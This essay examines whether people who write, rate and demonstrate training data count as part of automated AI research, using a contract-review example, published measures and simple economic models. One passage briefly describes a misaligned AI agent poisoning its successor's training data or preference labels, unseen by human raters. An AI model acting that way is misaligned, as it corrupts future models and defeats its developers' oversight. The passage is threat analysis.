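# Human text and human feedback as remaining inputs to automated AI research

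## Where human writing, ratings and demonstrations enter the making of a model

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build their successors by writing the training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. AI systems already do a good deal of this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that they carried out on their own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet these systems learn from material that people made, and developers still pay people to make more of it. If AI systems did all the coding, experiments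 and analysis at a developer, but several thousand contractors still wrote examples and rated answers for the next model to learn from, would that developer's research be fully automated?

A lot depends on what those contractors do and at which stage of making a model their work is used. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from Microsoft's AI laboratory, is a useful example because its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the data stage by stage. The company also did not train the model on the output of other firms' models, which makes the human contribution easier to see. This section uses one skill, reviewing a commercial contract, to show what people have to supply at each stage before a model can learn it.

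### Text

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1, then another 3.55 trillion in a later phase that emphasised science, mathematics and code. The text came from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, some of it publicly available and some licensed.

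Hardly any of the people who wrote this material were working for an AI developer at the time. For contract review, the writers include companies that put their agreements on the public record, judges who explained why a clause failed, professors who wrote textbooks, and people who answered questions about indemnities on forums.

An AI system could instead supply synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes or alters. Microsoft AI chose to use none of it in pre-training and tried to filter machine-written pages out of its web data. Language models helped sort the data, but when one cleaned up a web page, it could only keep or delete passages. Other developers mix human and synthetic text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, alongside web text and partners' archives. OpenAI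 also uses specialised models to add data for languages, tasks and formats where specialised data is scarce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists synthetic text, along with a portion that comes from physical texts the company acquired.

Neither company gives the proportions. Both published their documents because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to summarize their training content. For the amount of text, each company ticked the top band on the form, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The AI Accountability Lab, which assessed 80 such summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency*, criticizes vagueness and missing information in them. The summaries are therefore good evidence that a kind of data went into a model, but they show almost nothing about how much of it was used.

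### Demonstrations

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given. If a user gives it a contract and asks for a review, it may well continue the contract instead of reviewing it. Developers therefore use post-training to shape how the model behaves. One standard method is imitation, in which they collect demonstrations, or worked examples of a task done well, and train the model to reproduce them.

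For contract review, a demonstration might be a forty-page supply agreement, the full review that a lawyer would send to her client and, ideally, the steps she took to produce it. The steps matter because the public record mostly lacks them. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, makes the same point about spreadsheets, noting that a developer may have plenty of finished financial models but no record of anyone building one. Developers turn to experts to fill such gaps. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work for GPT-6 Astra, and Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

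The AI substitute for a human demonstration is one produced by a model, either a different model or an earlier version of the same one. Microsoft AI used this method for reasoning. Its model had not been trained on any worked chains of reasoning when it began the next phase of training, and was given only a short prompt asking it to think before answering. It learned by trial and error, and the company then trained a fresh copy of the underlying model to imitate its successful attempts. About a million attempts were enough for the copy to match the performance of the model that had produced them. Microsoft AI calls this self-distillation and also uses it to carry skills over to the next base model.

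No person wrote those demonstrations, but people wrote most of the problems, and the answers used to decide which attempts succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes synthetic data as generally making post-training "less labour-intensive", which seems about right for this case.

### Ratings and the reward model

Many people who could not write a first-rate contract review can tell which of two is better, and even an expert can compare two reviews much faster than write one. Developers therefore collect preference labels. To produce one, an annotator (a person, usually a contractor, whom a developer pays to label, rate, write or check training data) reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. Our lawyer reads two reviews of the supply agreement, notices that one missed the automatic renewal, and picks the other.

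Nobody could label every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, on the labels they have. They fit a statistical model of choice to many thousands of comparisons, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the sort of answer that annotators preferred. It can then score any number of new answers without more labels. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

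Several groups of people do the rating. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which the worker tries to provoke a bad answer. Users also contribute when they press a feedback button or allow Anthropic to train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's own staff may contribute too, through their everyday use of versions that the public never sees.

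AI feedback can replace human feedback here too, with a model doing the comparing or scoring, usually from written instructions about what to look for. Microsoft AI's rewards come from running code, a trained reward model or an AI judge of this kind, depending on the subject. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes every loop in which a system improves itself as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. That claim is harder to support when the aim is to learn how people react. Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, gives this as the reason for using human preference data, which helps the company learn whether better benchmark scores make for a better experience. An AI judge can predict that, but someone eventually has to check the prediction against people's reactions.

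### Automatic checks, rubrics and training environments

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models apply to almost anything, but that they need preference labels and their scores can be hard to explain. Where a program can check the answer, developers prefer a verifiable reward, which is a training score from an automatic test.

In MAI-Thinking-1's science and mathematics training, every example pairs a question with a known answer. The model makes up to 128 attempts at it, and algebra software or an AI judge compares each final answer with the known one. For programming problems, the attempt runs against a set of test cases. What counts is how an attempt does relative to the rest of its group:

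$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 32 of 128 attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0 (leaving aside small adjustments for length and language), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 128 attempts fail, or all succeed, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Microsoft AI therefore discards problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 80% of attempts succeed. As the model improves, more problems pass the 80% limit, and the developer has to find harder ones.

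Most of the problems come from human writing. Microsoft AI used language models to extract more than 5 million from textbooks, academic papers, forum discussions, competition archives and material from vendors. The models found the questions, matched them to answers printed elsewhere in the book and rewrote proofs and multiple-choice questions into a form that a program could check. A judge model also checked official answers that the company's strongest solver rarely reached. It compared each one with the solver's usual answer, without knowing which was which, and Microsoft AI dropped the problem if the judge preferred the solver's. Documents seldom contain thorough test cases for programming problems, so the company relied on targeted sources and vendors for its 160,000 competitive programming problems.

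Contract review yields to automatic checking only in part. The lawyer can plant a contradiction between clauses 14 and 22, and a program can check whether the model's answer names both. Whether the advice is any good is another matter, and for this developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a grader marks the answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should not, and the grader's verdict $V_j$ is 1 if the answer fits the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

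$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

so that a perfect answer scores 1. Say the lawyer writes four criteria for the supply agreement. The review should spot that the liability cap leaves out data breaches (+5), warn about the automatic renewal (+3) and propose replacement wording (+2), and it should not cite a clause that the contract does not contain (−4). A review that catches the liability problem and offers new wording, but misses the renewal and invents a clause, scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Without the invention it would have scored 0.7.

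The grader is normally an AI model. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on part of a set of 402 requests. Experts had curated about seven yes-or-no criteria for each request, and the AI grader cost about $12 for the whole run. Plesner and colleagues used AI graders on medical, financial and legal tasks, with a pool of only 225 legal tasks for training. With rubrics, people specify what a good answer contains instead of marking answers. A modest number of rubrics can support a lot of training, since a grader can apply each one to as many attempts as the developer wants. The next step would be for AI systems to write the criteria too, which Forethought expects them to do for AI research tasks, where the developer can closely observe what goes wrong.

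Training environments are the most elaborate things people build for this stage. Each is a simulated workplace or software system with tasks and a scoring rule, in which the model learns by trial. An environment for the contract might contain a folder of earlier drafts, an inbox with the client's instructions and a word processor. The model searches the folder, edits the agreement and sends it back, and the environment scores the result with automatic checks, a rubric or both. Building one takes software engineers as well as lawyers. Some environments use work that people have already done as the answer key. Forethought describes ones in which a model has to replicate a complex piece of real software. An AI system could in principle design the whole environment, including the tasks and the scoring, and here too Forethought expects that it will.

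People also supply material that developers use to test models, not to train them. Microsoft AI keeps nearly 40 private test sets, some consisting of worked solutions it commissioned from vendors, and uses them to choose between designs and data mixtures. Without such tests, a developer would have trouble telling which of its experiments had worked.

### Stored and new human data

All of these inputs can be stored or new. Stored human data already exists, and a developer can reuse it without further human work. New human data is what people must still produce for the next model. Whether data is stored or new depends on the model. For example, a rubric that a lawyer writes this month is new for the model now in training and stored for every later model.

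Most of the data used to make MAI-Thinking-1 was stored before the project used it. Its web pages run up to September 2025 and its books and journals up to March 2026. If a successor learned only from stored texts, demonstrations, labels and rubrics, and AI systems did every other job, making it would require no new human work. Its knowledge of contracts would still come from the judges, professors and lawyers whose work was stored.

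It is less clear how long an archive stays useful, and this probably depends on what it contains. A textbook answer in algebra stays useful indefinitely, while problems become less useful as models learn to solve them. Preference labels record how people judged an older model's answers, and a reward model trained on them may be a poor guide to kinds of answers that were not in its training data. Forethought adds that human writing about today's AI methods will help less once AI systems have invented different ones. User feedback, however, keeps supplying new human data without anyone being hired to produce it.

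The usual definitions of automated AI research don't mention these human inputs. Chen and colleagues borrow Anthropic's phrase "closing the loop" for agents that design and train their successors. Forethought's milestone is the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Neither definition settles whether the lawyer's work is part of AI research, although Chan and colleagues count better data and training environments among the advances that AI research produces. If she is part of the research effort, the effort is not fully automated while it needs her. She could also be treated as a supplier, like the electricity company, and left out of the count. A third option is to set the classification aside and ask how much AI progress would slow if she and everyone like her stopped work tomorrow.

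## Whether people who make training data are part of AI research

Suppose a lawyer writes a model review of a supply agreement, adds four marking criteria and sends both to an AI developer, which trains its next model on them. Whether she is doing AI research has to be inferred from definitions of automated AI research that were mostly written with someone else in mind, usually an employee who writes training code and chooses experiments. These definitions are still relevant to her case because they list the activities that make up AI research, the people whose work is measured and the things that research needs from outside. But the same document often supports both answers.

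### The case for counting them in

Making training data looks like a step in making the model, much as writing the training code is. A lawyer's review used in training changes how the model handles contracts, unlike the electricity that powers training, which does not shape the model's behavior.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, treats data as part of AI research. The paper uses "handoff" for the process by which a company passes its AI research to its own agents, which includes carrying out the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Data falls under carrying out the work, alongside research code. It includes the text for pre-training, which someone has to produce and filter, and the reward signal that guides post-training. Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their successors with no human direction,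 execution, review or authorisation. A rater who chooses between two contract reviews supplies a reward signal through the reward model. On a literal reading, she is a human carrying out research work, so handoff is not complete at the developer using her ratings.

Pistillo and colleagues never mention contractors, however. They write about "human personnel", which could mean everyone a company pays or only its staff. Their conclusion that the leading companies are close to handing off all of the execution, including the reward signal, suggests that they meant staff. But the figures they give are about code and research work in general. For example, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Anthropic's system card shows that it engages workers to choose between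 answers. If those workers count as personnel, the conclusion needs evidence about data as well as code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a similar end point, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Developing a successor would ordinarily include producing the data it learns from. But Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next), and it doesn't list making data under either.

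An experiment in the same essay gives better support. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of a gap they could close, between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours. Among its caveats, Anthropic notes that humans chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, which it would hardly need to mention if writing a rubric were no part of the research. (That rubric scored the agents' findings, so it isn't quite the same thing as a lawyer's criteria for contract reviews.)

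People who study automation tend to count making data as part of AI research when AI systems do it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) places generating and collecting datasets within the design of experiments and describes synthetic data as increasingly important to the research pipeline. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), a technical report on a small open model from two Chinese institutes, describes what the team calls AI-native R&D, in which researchers direct agents at every stage, including data processing. If an agent that writes worked contract reviews has automated part of AI research, then the lawyers who wrote them before were presumably doing that part of the research by hand.

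Whether people who make training data count as part of AI research also should not depend on who employs them. A developer could dismiss two hundred full-time demonstration writers on Friday, and a vendor could hire them on Monday to write the same demonstrations for the same developer. If only the developer's own employees counted, its research would be closer to full automation on Monday than on Friday, even though the same people were doing the same work.

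The most detailed list of AI research tasks also includes work on data. It appears in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that breaks about a thousand American jobs into tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague to show how much of AI research has been automated. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Building covers both code and datasets. The article describes these as tasks at the leading AI companies and doesn't mention contractors, so it supports counting dataset building as AI research but doesn't settle whose hours to count. Epoch AI also cautions that AI systems may not need every task that human researchers do, such as writing memos for one another. The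 same might be true of human ratings if AI systems found another way to learn what they now learn from them.

People who worry about losing control of AI development have a further reason to count making training data as part of AI research, because whoever makes the data has some power over the next model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could corrupt its successor by poisoning the training data or the preference labels behind a reward model. Human raters aren't much of a safeguard, though. A rater sees two answers on a screen and knows nothing of the research plan, so a company could employ ten thousand raters without anyone understanding what its agents were working on.

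### The case for counting them out

Research in every field depends on things that researchers don't make. A chemistry laboratory run entirely by robots would still buy glassware and solvents, but few people would call it half-automated because humans helped make them. AI research similarly buys chips, electricity and data, and on this view a lawyer who makes training data is a supplier.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, in their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, sort things in roughly this way. They list four frictions that could slow AI progress even as AI systems take over the research:

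- diminishing returns to research
- limits on compute for experiments and on data for training
- tasks that are hard to automate
- slow processes such as long training runs

They list data with compute and give hard-to-automate tasks a separate entry. If they thought of making data as a research task that people still had to do, it would probably appear in that separate entry. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among humans, compute for experiments and compute for running AI workers. They include no category for data, so payments to data vendors might be counted under humans or left out.

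But their paper also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with chips. They focus mainly on an explosion driven by software, in which AI systems improve the software side of AI without waiting for better hardware, and they count better data among the software advances. In this scenario, AI research is therefore supposed to improve data, while its progress doesn't depend on better chips.

One argument for excluding the lawyer is that finding a better way to make data is research, while making the data is production. Microsoft AI learned something about training when it found that a fresh model could match an older one by imitating the older model's successful attempts, whereas nobody learns anything about training from the lawyer's fortieth contract review. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the gains coming mostly from the methods. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that better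 data accounts for a large fraction of the measured improvement in training efficiency. Some of that improvement will have come from better filtering, which is clearly research. Where it came from better demonstrations, the people who wrote them produced part of what has been counted as research progress.

Forethought's milestone, which it calls AI-human parity, fits the supplier view better. It compares a company's AI systems working alone with its human researchers working alone, and in the full version the researchers have no AI system developed after 2020. Forethought expects that, at parity, humans and AI systems together would achieve far more than humans alone, perhaps ten times as much, because they are good at different things. So parity is roughly where progress starts to speed up sharply, and people would still have a great deal to add at that point.

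Forethought describes companies paying experts for demonstrations but doesn't say whether those experts count as researchers. The natural reading is that they and the human raters stay in place on both sides of the comparison, as the chips do, so their contribution mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel entirely, because researchers with no AI system newer than 2020 would have no AI judge worth using and would need many more human raters. Removing the people who make data from the AI side alone would mix up how good AI systems are at research with how well they learn without people. Forethought also expects human experts to keep helping with demonstrations, tests and training environments until fairly deep into an intelligence explosion, so it evidently doesn't take their presence as a sign that the explosion has yet to begin.

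OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the company's research organisation and calls every member a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. The company also states its goals as jobs. By September 2026 it had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The lawyer holds neither job. OpenAI doesn't mention outside contractors, so their exclusion is an inference from its definition of a researcher. That definition isn't much help to anyone who thinks making data is different in kind from research, because an employee who only wrote demonstrations would count as a researcher if she belonged to the research organisation.

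There is a separate argument for leaving out people who give preferences. When they say which of a model's answers they prefer, they are saying what the product should do, as a customer does. A machine that could design, build and fit a whole kitchen would still need the customer to tell it that she wanted drawers instead of cupboards, and kitchen-making would still count as fully automated. Microsoft AI's reason for collecting preferences, to learn what makes for a better experience, fits this argument well. Similarly, patients in drug trials don't become pharmacologists by reporting how a medicine affects them.

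The comparison with a customer suits a person who says which of two tones she likes. It is weaker when raters judge answers on behalf of users they will never meet, which is what developers usually hire them to do. It hardly applies when the rater is looking for mistakes. A lawyer who prefers the contract review that caught the automatic renewal is right about the contract, whatever the client likes. The comparison fits demonstrations even less, because people who write them make examples for the model to copy, and customers don't normally build a sample drawer for the fitter to copy.

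### What the published measures would record

The choice also affects the numbers companies report. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do, and describes these ratings as subjective.

| Rating | What the AI system contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing, which doesn't change how people do the work |
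| 2 | Real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a manager asks an agent to improve a model's contract reviews. The agent decides it needs preference labels, writes the instructions, orders 20,000 comparisons from a vendor, throws out the careless ones and trains a reward model on the rest. The manager approves the budget and the result. If the comparisons count as a purchase, the agent led the task and earns a 4. If making them counts as part of the task, lawyers put in most of the hours and a 4 seems too high. The right rating is then hard to determine, because the lower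 ratings describe a person directing the work with help from an AI system, whereas here the AI system directs the work and people help.

Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research work, which is level 4 on this scale, and that over 90% of the work is at level 3 or above. None of the research it measured was at level 5. Pistillo and colleagues, who quote these figures, don't say whether the measurements cover contractors' work.

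OpenAI's best-known figure is the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organisation, which was 3.1 in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 people, that ratio means 3,100 agent workdays a day. Counting another 1,000 full-time raters and writers who work for outside vendors would lower it to 1.55. OpenAI sorts its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, one of which covers building datasets, so an agent's work on a dataset can raise the ratio, while a contractor's work on the same dataset doesn't lower it. A consistent ratio would count dataset work by both agents and contractors, or by neither.

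Contractors ought to be easier to find in money than in working time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures of research automation and its effects, one of which is the capital share of research spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{research compute costs}}{\text{labour} + \text{compute} + \text{other research costs}} \times 100$$

As AI systems take over work from people, compute's share of research spending should rise. The proposal doesn't mention contractor pay. If a company books that pay as research spending, it lowers compute's share by the same amount whether it is filed under labour or other costs, so the measure wouldn't show it as labour. If the company books it elsewhere, say as a product cost, the measure excludes it.

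Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on research compute, $1.5 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on data from contractors, so its capital share is 80%. If it replaces the contractors with AI judges and synthetic data that cost $0.1 billion to run, the share rises to 8.1 / 9.6, or about 84.4%. If it keeps the contractors but moves their pay to another budget, the share rises to 8 / 9.5, or about 84.2%. Someone outside the company who saw only the capital share would have great difficulty telling these two changes apart.

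Research can also depend heavily on something that accounts for a small share of spending. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that research could be mostly automated and still be held up by a single activity that only humans do, such as setting the direction of research, and that automating that activity could speed up progress sharply while barely changing the measures. If human ratings were what held research up, the half a billion in the example would not show it.

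The measures that track people don't settle the question either. One records how much time researchers spend writing code, designing experiments, analysing results and reviewing AI output. It has no entry for making data, although the same paper counts generating datasets as part of designing experiments. Another measure counts AI researchers at each company and excludes staff in products, business, operations, marketing and law. It doesn't list annotators as people to count or to exclude. A company might even exclude a lawyer who writes its rubrics because she is legal staff, though this is presumably unintended.

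In a footnote, Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention a broader version, Trammell's network-adjusted capital share. It would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. It would count the lawyer's work however the accounts classified her, but it would also count the work of people who make chips and run power stations, so it can't separate her work from theirs.

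### Five cases

The two views are easier to test when stated as rules. Under the inclusive rule, any human work that goes into training data counts as AI research. Under the supplier rule, only choosing, designing, running and interpreting experiments counts as research, and training data is an input to it. In the table, "seed examples" are a few examples that a person writes so that a model can generate many more like them.

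| Case | Inclusive rule | Supplier rule | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum answer about indemnities from 2014 | Research work | Outside research | Inclusive rule: the writer had never heard of language models |
| A contractor who picks the better of two answers | Research work | A bought input | Supplier rule: an AI judge in the same role counts as automated research |
| A doctor who writes a rubric for medical answers | Research work | Bought expertise | Supplier rule: her criteria decide what training rewards |
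| A staff researcher who writes twenty seed examples | Research work | Research by job title, supply by activity | Supplier rule: it gives two answers |
| A user who presses thumbs-down | Research work | Customer feedback | Inclusive rule: every complaint becomes research |

Defenders of the inclusive rule will want to narrow it to work that people do for the purpose of training models. That excludes the forum writer and the user who pressed the button because the answer annoyed her. But under the narrower rule, a developer could make its research count as more automated by no longer paying raters and instead asking its users to choose between two answers shown side by side. It would get the same kind of label and train the same reward model on it. The dismissed demonstration writers raised the same problem for anyone who counts only people on the payroll. A defender can accept the result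 and say that a job really has disappeared, since the people who provide the labels no longer do so as work. That seems fair when the clicks are incidental to using the product, and less fair if the product keeps asking people for ratings all day.

The inclusive rule also needs a date. Stored labels take no new human work, so both rules can allow a fully automated successor to learn from them. (How far such a developer would get without new labels is a separate question.)

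The supplier rule is harder to defend for the paid rater. On Pistillo and colleagues' list, an AI system that supplies the reward signal has taken over research work. If the rater was only a supplier, replacing her automated a supplier's job, as a new turbine control system might at a power station. Defenders of the rule can accept this, but they would then have to stop citing AI ratings and synthetic data as evidence of automated AI research, and they could give *ZGCM-1*'s agents no credit for their work on data. They can reply that the inclusive rule has trouble with the rater too, since a developer could not claim full automation if one person rated answers for an afternoon each year. That seems to be a problem with the word "full" more than with the rule, and the developer could simply report the small amount of human rating that remains.

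The staff researcher's case shows how hard it is to separate research from data supply by looking at what someone does. While she writes her twenty examples, she may well be testing an idea about what the model can learn from them, and a defender of the supplier rule can call that an experiment. Writing twenty thousand examples would be production, but nobody could say at which example in between she stopped doing research. The line would be even harder to draw if developers recorded people's screens to teach AI systems the research workflow, as Forethought suggests they might. A researcher who debugged a training run while the company recorded her would be doing research and supplying data at the same time.

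The doctor is the hardest case for the supplier rule. Her rubric might give +5 for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and −4 for recommending a dose without asking about other medicines, and those numbers go straight into the reward. Research staff also decide what counts as a good result, and OpenAI includes writing evaluations among the steps by which its researchers improve a model. Her lack of machine learning knowledge matters little, since OpenAI counts project managers as researchers. The best reply is that she contributes medical knowledge, as someone who writes a medical textbook does, and that the research is choosing to train with rubrics, picking the grader and checking whether the model improves. This is reasonable if the staff treat her criteria as raw material and adjust the weights themselves. But if she sets the weights, sees how the model learns to exploit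 them and changes them for the next run, she is designing part of the training.

Whether she counts as part of AI research hardly matters for Forethought's parity test, because she could do the same work under both conditions. The distinction is important for the claim that AI systems develop their successors with no human execution. A developer that needs her to write new criteria for each model can't make that claim, whichever budget pays her.

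## Judging automation by what would happen if new human data stopped

A developer might keep paying the doctor after it no longer needs her criteria, perhaps because hospitals like to hear that a doctor wrote them. Her contract is therefore weak evidence that AI progress depends on her. The third way of judging automation is to estimate how much AI progress would slow if she and everyone else who makes training data stopped work. This doesn't require deciding whether she counts as a researcher.

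Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines full automation of AI research with a similar test. She would call the leading AI company's research fully automated if firing all its technical staff slowed its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, though she admits that the threshold is arbitrary. Her test removes only staff, so contractors at data vendors would presumably keep rating answers. A test for human data has to remove the contractors instead, and it can use the same 25% threshold.

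Two of Cotra's other milestones also apply to data. Research reaches "adequacy" when machines can make any progress without people, however slow. A developer would reach it for data if its models still improved a little after it stopped getting new human data. Research reaches "supremacy" when removing people speeds it up, as in chess, where a human partner can only hold a computer back. Human ratings could reach that point in a subject where AI judges were so much better than human raters that adding more human labels made the model worse. Cotra also points out that the loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%. Farming would stop without people, but yields would probably also fall by well over 90% without machines. Likewise, if progress fell by 60% without new human data, it wouldn't follow that AI-made data had been responsible for only 40% of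 progress.

### Three ways to stop the supply

The answer depends on what exactly stops. There are at least three versions of the test:

- **No new human data.** From a chosen date, nobody writes, rates or demonstrates anything for training, and the developer collects no new human web text or user feedback. It keeps everything it already has.
- **A fixed yearly amount.** People go on supplying data, but no more each year than they do now.
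- **No human data at all.** The developer loses its stored human data as well.

Deleting the stored data would be a strange test of automation because, taken strictly, it would also remove the AI systems that do the research, since they learned from human text. Human scientists would fail an equivalent test because they learned from textbooks. The test shows whether AI depends on what people have already written, which it plainly does, but those people have finished that work and don't have to be paid for it again.

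Stopping only new human data is a suitable test of the claim that AI systems develop their successors with no human work. Holding new human data to a fixed yearly amount is closer to what economists study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as a speed-up in AI capabilities that AI systems can sustain without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Under this definition, thousands of people can be at work throughout, as long as progress doesn't require a growing number of them.

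A developer could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose it relies on AI judges but buys 2,000 comparisons from lawyers every year to check that the judges still agree with lawyers. Its progress might accelerate for years while it keeps buying the comparisons, but go wrong if it could no longer get them.

A fixed yearly amount of new human data would also provide less data for each step of progress if research sped up. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a developer with the same contractors as before would get only a tenth as much new human data in that time. A milder shortage of web text may occur even without full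 automation, because they expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

### When the developer has to wait

People might hold up AI research simply by being slow. Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, and for five of them everything stops while the developer waits for lawyers and raters to send in their work. AI systems then make the other 95 days of work 100 times faster, so that it takes 0.95 days. The cycle now takes 5.95 days, which makes it about 17 times faster, not 100. In general, if a fraction $w$ of the cycle is waiting and the rest becomes $s$ times faster,

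$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

With $w = 0.05$, the overall speed-up can never exceed 20, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. This is Amdahl's law, which a commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies to AI research: if AI gives no help with 1% of the work, progress can become at most 100 times as fast. The commenter grants that this is too simple, because an AI system with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow steps elsewhere. For example, a developer that needed half as many rounds of human data would spend half as long waiting for it.

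The cycle would still run seventeen times faster than today. But waiting, which took up 5% of the old cycle, would take up 84% of the new one, so the developer would have a strong reason to accept somewhat worse ratings from an AI judge if they arrived in minutes.

If the raters work while the experiments run, the cycle still takes as long as the slower of the two. At first the raters need five days and the experiments 95, so the raters cause no delay. Once the experiments take less than a day, the developer has to wait for the raters, and the cycle can't drop below five days. Splitting the job among more people can shorten this, since a hundred lawyers can compare pairs of answers much faster than one, but it helps less with a single demonstration that takes one lawyer a week.

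Ordering ahead can eliminate the wait. If the developer knows in January what data it will want until June, it can place all the orders at once and have a new batch arrive every day. Each batch still takes five days to make, but the supply is now limited by the number of people available to fill the orders, not by how long each order takes.

This only works if the developer can describe the data before it has the model. It can order contract problems in advance, but it can't order ratings of answers that the next model hasn't written yet, or ask the doctor to correct a rubric before she has seen how the model exploits it. Some data also has to come from using the finished system. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before developers can train on those failures. Collecting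 the failures takes time, and people may not want to test a system that still has bugs. This should be less of a problem in AI research, because agents can quickly test a change to an AI system and see whether it helped, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note. In biology, agents may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback.

### When AI-made data can take over

The delay calculation assumes that the developer needs the same human contribution every time, but the developer may be able to use more AI-made data instead. How much that helps depends on how well AI-made data can replace the human contribution.

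Let $H$ be the human data a developer can use and $A$ the AI-made data, both measured relative to today, so that $H = A = 1$ at the start. Give human data a weight of 0.1. Economists often combine two inputs in this way:

$$D = \left(0.1\,H^{\rho} + 0.9\,A^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $D$ is the total amount of useful data, and the exponent $\rho$ sets how easily one kind replaces the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are perfect substitutes. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, $D = H^{0.1}A^{0.9}$. At $\rho = -1$ the two are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. All the numbers are illustrative, including the 0.1.

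Now suppose AI systems produce 1,000 times as much data as before. The table gives the amount of useful data if human data stays the same, halves or disappears.

| How the two kinds of data combine | $H = 1$ | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 900.1 | 900.05 | 900 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 501 | 468 | 0 |
| Strong complements | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0 |

Human data hardly matters any more if AI-generated data is a perfect substitute for it, but if the two are strong complements, useful data cannot rise above 10 while $H$ stays at 1, however much the AI systems produce.

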